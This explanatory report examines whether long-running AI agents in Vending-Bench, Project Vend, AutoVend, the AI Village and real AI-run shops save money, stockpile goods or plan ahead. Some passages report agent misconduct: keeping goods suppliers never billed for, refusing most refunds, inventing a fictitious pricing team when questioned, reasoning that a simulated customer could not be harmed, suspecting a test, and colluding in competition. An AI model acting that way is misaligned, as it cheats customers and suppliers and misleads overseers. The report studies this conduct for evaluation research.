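# Do long-running AI agents invest in the future? Evidence from Project Vend, Vending-Bench and the AI Village

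## What were the experiments, and what would count as investing in the future?

Long-running AI agents are programs in which a language model works on a task for days, weeks or months without a person directing each step. Since February 2025, researchers and companies have let such agents run small businesses, first in simulation and soon afterwards with real customers and money. Most of the businesses were vending machines, but a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm followed in 2026. A separate project, the AI Village, gave a group of agents open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. The organisers mainly wanted to find out whether agents could stay on task for so long. What the agents did with their money, stock, customers and notes also offers evidence on whether they gave anything up early for a later benefit.

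### Agents, context windows and notes

A language model reads text and writes a reply, and by itself it stops there. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest way to turn a model into an agent, which is to run it in a loop where it repeatedly calls tools, choosing each call based on its task and what happened in earlier rounds. A tool is a command that the surrounding program carries out for the model, such as sending an email or checking a bank balance. The program adds the result to the text so far and returns it all to the model, which then picks its next step.

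That text grows with every round, but a model can consider only a limited amount of it at once. Engineers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Backlund and Petersson set it at 30,000 tokens in most of their runs (a run is one complete trial of an agent). When Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the simulated business, the window was full after 51 simulated days on average. From then on, every new message pushed out the oldest, so the agent lost information such as a supplier's address or a decision to save for the winter unless it had written it down somewhere.

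Training sets the model's internal parameters, and in these experiments they do not change while the agent works, so any continuity over weeks has to come from text stored outside the model. Some designers use compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter summary. Most also provide memory tools, which are files, notes or databases where the agent can save text to read later. The agents in *Vending-Bench* had a scratchpad, a store for text filed under labels, and a database they could search by meaning. A plan that pays off in two months therefore depends on the agent recording it and rereading it at the right time. An agent may drop an investment simply because the text describing it is gone.

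### The simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a startup founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, built the first Vending-Bench. The agent begins with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. It searches for wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and sends a helper agent to stock the machine and collect cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies. A formula calculates sales from price, weekday, season and weather, so the agent has busy months to prepare for.

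The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, so an agent that does little each day gets more days. The longest-lasting model reached day 222. The score is net worth, which is cash (including cash still in the machine) plus unsold stock at its wholesale cost.

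*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to the original benchmark, fixes the length of a run at one year and changes the score. The agent again starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if the fee goes unpaid for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year and that unrealised profits do not count, so unsold stock is then worth nothing. Problems are also more likely than in the original. Suppliers may overcharge or switch the terms of an offer, deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. These risks give an agent reasons to keep spare cash or a second supplier. Andon Labs also added better note-taking and a reminder system to help the agent plan.

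Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these agents at one location, each with its own machine. They can undercut one another, trade or cooperate, but each is scored only on its own balance. They email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a small number of trials, with six solo runs per model followed by four Arena games.

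AutoVend is a larger simulation from a different group. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, give one agent 20 machines, a shared warehouse, a catalogue of 1,372 products and 40,000 Chinese yuan for 180 simulated days. They based the demand on sales records from a real vending company. Goods usually take three days to arrive and expire 30 or 90 days after that. Storage costs 0.03 yuan per item per day, and every visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. The agent has a notebook of 6,000 characters, roughly two pages, which survives compaction. Its instructions ask it to maximise the following sum at the end of the run:

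net assets = B + Σ cₖhₖ

Here B is cash, cₖ is what one unit of product k cost, and hₖ is the number of unexpired units of that product on shelves, in the warehouse or on the way. This is the same as net worth. Every morning the agent also receives a message with the day's number out of 180.

These rules change which investments are sensible. Suppose an agent with $1,000 buys $300 of cola, which arrives just before the run ends. In the first Vending-Bench its score is still $1,000, because the cola counts at cost. In Vending-Bench 2 the score falls to $700. A cash reserve protects the agent from an early end in both versions of Vending-Bench, but not in AutoVend, where cash can go below zero without interest and without stopping the run. An agent that hoards stock in one simulation and cash in another may therefore simply be following different rules.

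A simulated year is also not a year of waiting. Runs of the first Vending-Bench took five to ten hours of real time. At that pace the 3,000 to 6,000 messages of a Vending-Bench 2 run would take something like 8 to 30 hours, though newer models may spend longer on each message. An agent can pass a quiet month by calling the tool that skips to the next day about thirty times. It pays the daily fees, but it does not have to sit through the month, and no real customer has the time to forget it or to tell a friend about it. What a long horizon demands of an agent in a simulation is mostly that it keep hold of a purpose across a great deal of intervening text. (Horizon here means how far ahead the consequences lie that affect an agent's choice.)

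### The real deployments

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted about a month in spring 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* prints part of the agent's instructions, which were to generate profits and avoid bankruptcy, meaning a balance below $0. The printed part gives no end date. It says the storage space holds about 30 of each product and warns against orders much larger than that, so a lack of stockpiles would reveal little about what the agent would do without that guidance. Claudius talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and kept notes because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed its context window. The setup was partly artificial, since Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent and many customers were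 employees trying to trick it.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and the shops expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on this phase, lists several additions, including a customer database, a display of what each item had cost, reminders, an agent that made merchandise and an agent that acted as chief executive. The executive agent set targets, including $15,000 of revenue in a quarter, so Claudius had short deadlines within an open-ended job. Anthropic kept changing the set-up and does not clearly separate the phases, which makes it hard to attribute later improvements to any one change.

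Andon Labs also ran machines at other companies, with seven in all by August 2025. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a scheduled daily prompt for the agent to reflect on its goals and actions. AutoVend's daily message likewise repeats the instruction to maximise net assets. An agent that still pursues profit in its third month may therefore be responding to that morning's reminder, so its persistence is not necessarily a sign of purpose.

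Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, opened in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and handed the premises to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SFist (2026) reports that Luna's task was to create a shop for less than $100,000 and turn a profit, although the founders did not expect it to earn much. Two full-time workers staff the shop, and Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it settles matters such as prices, orders and staff schedules alone, but takes missing tools and "strategic uncertainties" to what it calls the Board. Humans may therefore help make some of the decisions with the longest horizon.

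An agent called Mona manages the Stockholm café and started work on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that its instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools when it needed them. Mona ran first on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and later on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) presents the café's results before and after the switch, but the comparison is not fair because only the first model managed the café during the weeks of launch publicity.

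The AI Village gave its agents assigned goals rather than a business to run. From April to December 2025, its organisers set 16 goals, a new one every one to four weeks, for a changing group of agents built on 19 models. Each agent had its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and all of them shared a group chat. They worked two hours each weekday at first and about four later, so a four-week goal allowed at most about 80 hours of work. Agents kept their memory from one goal to the next, and even retired agents could return with theirs intact, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. This makes the Village the best place to look for preparation that outlasts a single goal. Tekofsky also warns that it is not a controlled experiment, so it can show that a behaviour happens but not how often.

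| Experiment | Real or simulated | Calendar time | Simulated time | Assigned goal | Known end date | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Simulated | 5–10 hours per run | Varies; 222 days at most | Run one vending machine as a business | No fixed day; stops at 2,000 messages | Net worth |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated | Roughly 8–30 hours (estimate) | One year | Largest bank balance after a year | Yes | Final balance |
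| Arena | Simulated, with rivals | A computer run, as above | One year | Same, against competitors | Yes | Each agent's own final balance |
| AutoVend | Simulated | A computer run of about 500–4,000 tool calls | 180 days | Largest net assets at the end | Yes, with a daily count | Net worth |
| Project Vend, phase one | Real | About a month | None | Make profits, avoid bankruptcy | None in the published instructions | No formal score; Anthropic tracked the shop's value |
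| Project Vend, phase two | Real | Several months of 2025 | None | Make profits, meet the executive agent's targets | None overall; weekly and quarterly targets | No formal score; Anthropic tracked profit |
| AI Village | Real | Nine months of 2025, a few hours each weekday | None | A new open-ended goal every 1–4 weeks | Each goal gives way to the next | No common score |
| Andon Market (Luna) | Real | Since April 2026 | None | Spend under $100,000 and turn a profit | None reported; three-year lease | No formal score |
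| Stockholm café (Mona) | Real | Since April 2026 | None | Run the café profitably | None reported | No formal score; Andon Labs tracks profit before fixed costs |

Only the simulations have fixed end dates and repeated trials. The real deployments have customers who can come back next month, but each happened only once. Another weakness of simulations is simulation awareness, an agent's stated belief that its surroundings or customers are not real. Petersson describes a model that considered withholding a refund because a simulated customer could not be harmed. An agent that reasons this way might neglect its reputation in a simulation but protect it in a real shop, or it might behave the same way in both, and the simulation alone cannot show which.

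### What counts as an investment

Investing in the future here means giving up something now, such as money or time, for a benefit expected later in the run or after it. An agent invests when it refunds a doubtful complaint to keep a customer, or when it spends part of its working time writing instructions for its own later use.

The word "expected" is the hardest part to apply. A purchase that happens to pay off is not an investment if the later benefit played no part in the decision, and a purchase that fails may well have been one. Waste is easy to confuse with investment because both begin with spending more than the moment requires. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) records that fresh tomatoes kept spoiling during Mona's first weeks, and that the agent ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The order was meant for more than the day's trade, but it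 was a poor idea. Whether an agent looks ahead is a separate question from whether it judges well, and profit figures combine the two.

Talking about the future does not meet the definition either. Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna argued in a post that novelty would not sustain a three-year lease and that the shop would have to be good enough to bring people back. The argument was about the long term, but Luna gave up nothing by making it, and was replying to sceptical comments on an internet forum. Turning down a quick sale to keep a regular customer would be better evidence.

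The time horizon also matters. Nearly every shop buys goods before it sells them, so an agent that restocks on Monday for Tuesday's customers trivially meets the definition. The interesting cases are those where the benefit is weeks away, or where the agent had an easier, more immediate option.

### One order, three explanations

If an agent sells about 40 cans of cola a week and then orders 240, enough for six weeks, at least three things could explain the order.

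It could come from the **assigned goal**, meaning the aim and any end date in the agent's instructions. The agent has to make as much money as it can by the end of the year, the supplier charges less for large orders, and summer is coming. The order is then a means to a result somebody else chose, and the agent is interested in the future only as far ahead as its instructions cover.

It could come from a **lasting goal of the agent's own**, meaning one that the instructions did not supply and that the agent keeps across tasks. Examples would be a general tendency to accumulate resources or a goal of keeping the business going after the experiment ends. Training could easily produce such a goal, and it need not be far-sighted. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful led to many of Claudius's bad deals. If a model favours whoever is asking in every job it does, that is also a lasting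 goal by this definition, but it would tend to work against saving.

The behaviour could also be a **reaction to context**, meaning that the text currently before the model explains it and there is no plan behind it. For example, three customers may have asked for cola that morning, or the agent may be repeating its last order of 240 cans. Shi and colleagues found something close to this in AutoVend, where an agent kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products and bought 80 more units of an item when 2,158 were already in the warehouse.

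In one sense everything a language model does is a reaction to context, since even its assigned goal reaches it as text. But the last explanation differs from the others in what should make the behaviour change. If the agent is pursuing a goal, it should order less when large orders stop serving that goal, even if the morning's messages stay the same. If it is reacting to the messages, its order should change with them, whether or not the cola will ever sell.

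So an experimenter could copy the agent's situation just before the order and change one thing at a time. The most obvious change is to move the end date. With one week left, about 200 of the cans would go unsold, so an agent trying to end with the highest balance should order only about 40. This test is useful in Vending-Bench 2 but hardly at all in AutoVend, where leftover cans count towards the final result at their purchase price and storing 200 of them for a week costs only 42 yuan. Placing big orders until the last day of AutoVend would therefore not show that an agent was indifferent to its goal.

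Removing the customers' messages is not a decisive test, because requests for cola are also real information about demand, and a careful planner would respond to them too. A better test keeps the messages and adds a line to the stock report showing 500 cans already in storage. If the agent still orders 240 cans, the profit goal is a poor explanation for the order. A lasting goal is harder to test, because it has to affect what the agent does even when its instructions don't support that goal. The experimenter would have to give the agent a different job in which supplies are useless and see whether it still gathers them.

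The agent's notes can help if it wrote them before it acted. If it writes in May about buying ahead of the summer, then rereads the note in June and acts on it, that is decent evidence of a plan. An explanation it gives afterwards is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have made it up. In Andon Labs' safety report, an Andon Labs employee asks one agent who makes sure its prices are fair, and the agent invents a pricing team and names its four members.

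Andon Labs has a method that would suit this kind of test. Petersson describes copying a real deployment at a chosen moment, including the agent's history, and continuing from there in simulation as many times as needed. The company used this method to replay a listener's request to a radio station run by an agent, 25 times for each model. Petersson reports that the agents showed much less sign of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The drinks order could be replayed the same way. But most of the evidence from real deployments comes from single histories that nobody has replayed. The AI Village keeps only one copy of each model, with one set of memories, so, as Tekofsky points out, it is impossible to tell whether a habit comes from the model or from what that copy happened to write down.

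## Did the agents save money?

An agent can save by keeping a reserve, which is cash it holds back to survive a few bad weeks. Spending on growth is just as much an investment, though the agent lets its cash fall now in the hope of larger takings later. Ending with more cash than at the start doesn't show that an agent did either, because good prices, lucky timing or hardly trading at all can produce the same result. Most of the published figures cover only that result, so evidence of a reserve or growth spending has to come from what the agents did along the way.

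The $2 daily fee in Vending-Bench suggests how large a reserve an agent needs. Three weeks without a sale cost only $42 in fees, so an agent mainly needs enough cash for its next order. But Vending-Bench 2 lasts a year, and a year's fees come to $730, which is more than the opening $500. An agent that spent nothing on goods would run out of money on day 250 and go bankrupt.

### Net worth without cash

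The first Vending-Bench results are from February 2025, and the models tested are long out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,217.93 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86, and a person who played once, for five hours, reached $844.05. Yet Backlund and Petersson found that only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than the $500 it started with. It was a Sonnet run, but not the one with the highest net worth.

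In Sonnet's richest run, most of the agent's wealth was in unsold goods. Late in that run, it emailed a supplier to change an order to 60 cans of Red Bull for $117, citing "current financial constraints". By its own count it was selling six or seven cans a day, so this was about nine days' supply. It may have been bargaining, but the email is consistent with a shortage of cash.

That doesn't make the agent reckless, since stock counted towards its score and the human player held about as much cash as Sonnet did on average. The results do show that these models were not piling up cash for its own sake.

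The averages also don't show how often the agents stopped running the business. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, and o3-mini in four. In Sonnet's worst run, the agent mistook a late delivery for a system failure and declared the business closed. It sold nothing and finished with $476, the opening $500 less twelve daily fees. That was still more than the average result of four other models, including GPT-4o, so money left over is not a reliable sign of prudence.

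In another poor Sonnet run, the agent did something closer to investing in growth. It blamed its low sales on the machine's location, looked into permits for a new site and arranged meetings with vendors about other places to trade. But sales were low because it did not understand how to stock the machine it had.

### Changing the starting money and the fee

Backlund and Petersson also varied the starting balance and the fee, running GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, five times per setting. They compared units sold rather than net worth, because changing the balance or fee directly changes net worth.

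| Starting balance | Daily fee | Effect on units sold |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2 | The standard setting |
| $100 | $2 | Far fewer |
| $2,500 | $2 | Slightly more, with large differences between runs |
| $500 | $5 | Limited; every run ended before day 100 |
| $500 | $0 | No increase |

The result of the $100 setting is easy to understand, because $100 covers at most 50 days of fees, and fewer once the agent has paid for its first order. A $5 fee also shortens the time the money lasts. The small effect of $2,500 is unsurprising too, because the agent had one machine with twelve slots and little else to spend the money on.

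Removing the $2 daily fee did not raise sales, even though the agent could no longer go bankrupt by failing to pay it and so had more time to find a supplier and recover from mistakes. Backlund and Petersson attribute this to the model apparently getting stuck in loops, waiting for the next day instead of working. Waiting took no money from the account, but each idle day used up some of the 2,000 messages after which the run stops, which the agent would not have learned from its inbox.

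An agent planning for its final result would have noticed the lost sales. GPT-4o mini looks more like an agent that reacts to the text in front of it, which might need a shrinking balance to prompt it to act. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because it comes from reading what the agent did and nobody tested it, for example by keeping the fee at zero and adding a daily reminder of missed sales. Nobody has published the same comparison for a recent model either.

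### Balances in Vending-Bench 2

Vending-Bench 2 scores models by their year-end bank balances, which have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in late 2025, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. By August 2026 Vending Times was reporting an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra passed $15,500 the next month. Andon Labs' straight-line fit through the record-setting models rises by $822 a month. The newest figures, from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from mid-November, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484.21.

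The table lists average final balances for several families of models, with older models first.

| Family | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Astra $15,515; GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | Opus 4.6 $8,018; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Opus 5 $11,182; Opus 5.5 $9,235 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable | Fable 5.1 $5,422; Fable 5.2 $9,628 |
| xAI's Grok | Grok 4.3 $35; Grok 4.5 $3,887; Grok 4.6 $9,047; Grok 4.7 $10,537 |

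Each figure averages only five or six runs, so small gaps mean little. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, for instance, but the margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's average is $2,094. Agents also make less money when they compete with each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 competed and averaged $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930 respectively, Andon Labs reported in September.

All of these balances are far below what the simulation allows. The research group Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year, or about $206 a day for 302 days. The estimate is calculated rather than taken from an actual run. If it is about right, Gemini 4 Carbon made a quarter of what a strong strategy could.

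None of this is strong evidence of thrift. The final balance can be written as

final balance = 500 + sales − goods − refunds − fees

and an agent can improve any of the terms without ever keeping a reserve. Andon Labs names two habits that the best models share, a steady rate of tool use throughout the year and skill at finding goods cheaply. Some of the money also came from worse conduct. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds.

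The leaderboard ranks agents by final balance, which doesn't show whether they kept money in reserve. Suppose one agent always keeps $300 untouched and finishes with $9,000, while another spends all its cash on stock every two weeks, is lucky that no supplier fails while it is out of money, and finishes with $12,000. The second agent ranks higher, although only the first saved for bad weeks. To tell them apart, we would need the lowest balance in each run and a record of what the agent did when a delivery failed to arrive. Andon Labs charts balances over the year, but it averages them across runs, which hides the low points of individual runs.

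An agent that accumulates cash is also pursuing its assigned goal, so its cash balance over time doesn't show whether it has a preference for money that it would carry into another task.

Caution can even reduce the final balance, as it did for Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth. According to Andon Labs, as relayed by 新智元, the agent placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices, and it paid about 40% more for the same goods because it bargained weakly. It also suspected throughout the year that it was being tested. Small orders keep more cash in hand from week to week, which looks like a reserve, but here they left the agent poorer by December. Andon Labs attributes the result only partly to the agent's reluctance to take risks, and says its memory was also poor.

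### Project Vend's discounts

Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, lost money in the first phase mostly by charging too little. It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them, and the shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes over Slack, and it let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Anthropic found only one case of Claudius raising a price because of high demand, when it raised the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

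Claudius gave Anthropic employees a standing 25% discount, and they made up about 99% of its customers. With the discount, a $2.50 drink that cost the shop $2.00 would sell for $1.88. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

A shop can sensibly lose money on a sale to win a regular customer, but little in Anthropic's account suggests that Claudius's discounts were this kind of investment. Claudius did not ask for repeat business in return, and reducing a price that a customer has already accepted gains a shop very little. It also passed up a sale that an agent building up either cash or goodwill should have made. Someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would bear the request in mind.

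The second phase went better. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as it progressed. But besides the newer models and the display of what each item had cost, several other things had changed:

- Claudius had revised instructions.
- Payment links let it collect money before it ordered.
- Anthropic required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which made its quotes higher and its promised waits longer.
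- The customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Nobody ran the shop with only one of these changes, though Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective. If that is right, the improvement is weaker evidence of the agent's foresight, because people designed the checks and made the agent follow them. Collecting payment in advance protects cash, but an agent may do it because the tool is there, without planning ahead.

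After Seymour Cash, the agent acting as chief executive, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The fall in discounts is therefore misleading on its own, because a refund or store credit gives up the whole price of an item and a discount only part of it. Seymour turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour.

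Anthropic decided to open shops in New York and London because employees elsewhere felt left out, so the expansion is not evidence that Claudius wanted to spend on growth. The agent's results improved, but it was still not safe with money in general. When Anthropic gave Wall Street Journal journalists a version of the shop, they talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

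### The café and the shop

The Stockholm café opened in April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing Associated Press figures, reported that by 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and its agent, Mona, had spent more than $16,000. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The same few weeks could be called a boom based on the takings or a disaster based on the budget.

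Andon Labs hoped that the early losses were mainly set-up costs, and InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) also attributes much of the spending to one-off items. This is partly reasonable, because Mona had arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. A café needs most of these, and they keep their value for years. Landymore instead blames needless supplies, such as 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Those were certainly a waste, but they can hardly account for most of $16,000.

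By November the café was no closer to a profit, although Mona had already paid the set-up costs, which suggests that those costs were not the main problem. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. Ten purchases would have to average $24 each to match the roughly $240 a day that the café took in its first weeks, when launch publicity helped sales. On many days the fees for running the language model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. In the simulation, those fees are not counted in the score and are small compared with it. Running GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year costs $810, and the model ends with more than $15,000 in the bank.

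Mona may once have accepted a loss on purpose. Distill Intelligence, a site that gathers news about companies, mentions an event on which the agent lost money for "strategic exposure". This is the nearest thing to deliberate spending on growth in any of the real businesses. But the evidence is a single line in a summary, and without Mona's notes from before the event, it is impossible to tell whether the agent planned to lose money for exposure or gave that reason afterward.

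Andon Market in San Francisco has a bigger budget but a similar problem. After five months, Luna's $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot. At that rate, about $8,000 a month, the money would run out well before the three-year lease ends. Later months will probably cost less, because fitting out a shop costs most at the beginning. But the reporter found no other customers inside on a sunny weekday afternoon, so the spending had not yet brought in much business.

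### Fifteen businesses in three days

Andon Labs' newest real-world test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, clearly shows the difference between keeping money and investing it. In the test, AI agents invent their own online businesses and compete for profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models started five businesses each on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business, and that all fifteen lost money.

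| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away customers, including an actor looking for work as Santa, because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule very strictly. Fable's business printing same-day funeral programmes brought in $338 from two sales but lost $503.

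Astra therefore kept the most cash, but it did not save it for anything. Fable spent money on Google advertisements, which might have helped its business grow, since every sale in the test came through them. But the advertising may not have been a good investment. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while human-run businesses typically manage about 4%, and 77 hours is too short for a satisfied customer to come back. Because the test was so short, spending very little was the winning choice, and an agent could choose it after careful calculation or out of excessive caution about the rules.

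## Did they stockpile goods?

A business can also invest in the future by buying stock. A shop that buys 200 cans today has less cash tonight but more to sell next month. A full storeroom may therefore be an investment, but it could equally be the result of careless ordering. To tell which, we need to know how much stock the business could use and why the agent ordered it.

### How much stock is sensible

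A shop has to reorder before it runs out, because deliveries take time. The usual rule is to order more when stock, including goods already on the way, falls to this level:

daily sales × delivery time in days + buffer

If a shop sells 10 cans a day and deliveries take three days, it needs 30 cans to get through the wait. A buffer of 10 more covers a busy day or a late delivery, so the shop should reorder when it has 40 left.

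The right size of buffer depends on the cost of running out and the cost of having stock left over. Suppose a café earns $6 from each loaf it turns into sandwiches and loses $2 on each loaf that goes stale. It should buy enough bread to meet all demand on 75% of days, which is 6 ÷ (6 + 2). A leftover can of cola does little more than take up space, so it makes sense for a shop to keep many more spare cans than spare loaves.

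Storage costs and spoilage limit how much stock is worth holding. In AutoVend, keeping one item in the warehouse for 30 days costs 0.90 yuan. If the item expires, the agent loses everything it paid for it, and it is fined 1,000 yuan for each expired item a customer buys. Low storage costs therefore don't justify holding more than the machines can sell before it expires. Vending-Bench 2 adds another limit, because unsold goods are worth nothing once the year ends.

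### Sonnet's Red Bull

The email in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its Red Bull order to 60 cans, in its richest run of the first Vending-Bench, also lists the agent's stock and sales. It had 46 cans left and was selling six or seven a day, with eight to ten at weekends. Taking 6.5 as the daily average, the new order would give it

(46 + 60) ÷ 6.5 ≈ 16 days of cover

This is a reasonable amount for a drink that keeps for months, and the timing was sensible too. Suppliers in the simulation deliver within a few days. If this order took five days, including a weekend with sales of ten cans a day, the agent would sell about 41 cans and have five left when the delivery came. In the email, the agent also described its stock as 62% depleted, which implies that it had started with about 120 cans. It was replacing part of what it had sold, and the figures it quoted show that it was planning a week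 or two ahead.

But goods piled up over the same run. Backlund and Petersson found that when the machine ran low, the agent tended to order new products instead of refilling it from the goods in storage, which they call a degree of mismanagement. The stored goods also cast some doubt on the calculation above, because if the 46 cans were only those in the machine, the agent had more than 16 days' supply. Either way, the stored goods were not a useful reserve, since the agent was not drawing on them when it needed goods. The mistake did not reduce its score, which valued unsold stock at cost.

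Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, ended up with unused stock for a different reason. It checked its storage once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods came later, but the agent never checked again. It emailed the supplier legal threats every day while the daily fee used up its cash.

### Twenty machines and one warehouse

AutoVend gives more recent evidence, and its rules make stock harder to manage. Each machine holds up to 200 items. Goods go first to the warehouse, and customers can buy them only after staff restock a machine, which costs the agent 35 yuan per visit and happens only on working days. A fuller machine sells faster, but displaying more than about five of the same item does not raise that item's sales further. The agent never sees how many customers left because the machine didn't have what they wanted.

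Shi and colleagues ran five models three times each and compared them with a stock-control rule, which is a fixed calculation that uses no language model. The rule estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales and sets a stock target by weighing lost sales against storage and spoilage, much as in the bread example. It refills the machines weekly. Before each purchase, it subtracts goods in stock or on the way from the target.

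| Model | Average net assets (yuan) | Average share of shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 88.9% | 0.60% |
| Stock-control rule | 210,970 | 64.7% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 60.7% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 82.4% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 32.5% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 42.3% | 0.60% |

All fifteen runs finished above the opening 40,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule, which a spreadsheet could calculate, in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. Every run used the same simulated world, so the ranking might change in a different one, but the gaps are large.

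Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, probably because it put few goods on sale rather than because it planned carefully. Its machines were completely empty on 25% of days. It also earned the most gross profit per yuan of stock, 0.059 yuan a day, probably for the same reason. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Kimi K3 kept leaving machines empty while the warehouse held products those machines could have sold.

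The 35-yuan visit fee doesn't seem high enough to justify leaving a machine empty. The real machines behind the simulation sold about 12 items a day each. If a snack sells for 6 yuan and half of that is profit, the profit from one ordinary day covers the fee. Sonnet and Kimi had already bought the goods and were paying to store them, so by skipping visits they lost most of the benefit of buying ahead.

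DeepSeek's model made the opposite mistake in one run. It restocked a campus machine on day 125 and went back the next day to add four items, although the machine had earned only 5.14 yuan in between. Its shelves were empty on an average of 1.67% of days, or three days in 180. The first delivery takes three days, so its machines seem to have had something to sell from then on. But keeping them stocked was not enough to make it rich. By late in the run, higher warehouse and visit costs were offsetting most of the extra gross profit it had gained since the early weeks.

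GPT-6.1 Sol provides the strongest evidence of planning. It kept its shelves almost 90% full, and none of its machines was completely empty after day 15. The simulated calendar starts on 1 January 2025 and includes China's public holidays, so it should contain the Spring Festival, a break of about a week when nobody could restock. To avoid an empty machine during that break, the agent would have needed to have the goods in place beforehand. But it could have done this without ever checking the calendar, by topping up every machine whenever it could.

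It is also unclear how much of GPT's lead came from its stock. Under AutoVend's demand formula, each product's attractiveness grows with the square root of how full the machine is. Keeping the machine 89% full, as GPT did, rather than 65%, the rule's average, therefore makes products about 17% more attractive and raises sales by less than that. GPT's gain over the opening balance was 58% larger than the rule's, so something else must have helped. It was probably not pricing, where GPT had the largest shortfall of the five models.

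### 2,158 units and 80 more

The purchase that looks most like hoarding is the one mentioned earlier, when the AutoVend agent Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product although it had 2,158 in its warehouse. Between days 136 and 169 of one run, it placed the same order for 21 products six times. It needed some of them, but others, including this product, had not sold at all in those weeks.

The agent needed only 100 units to display this product in all 20 machines, at five per machine, but it had more than 2,000. Storing them cost about 65 yuan a day, and the run had 11 days left.

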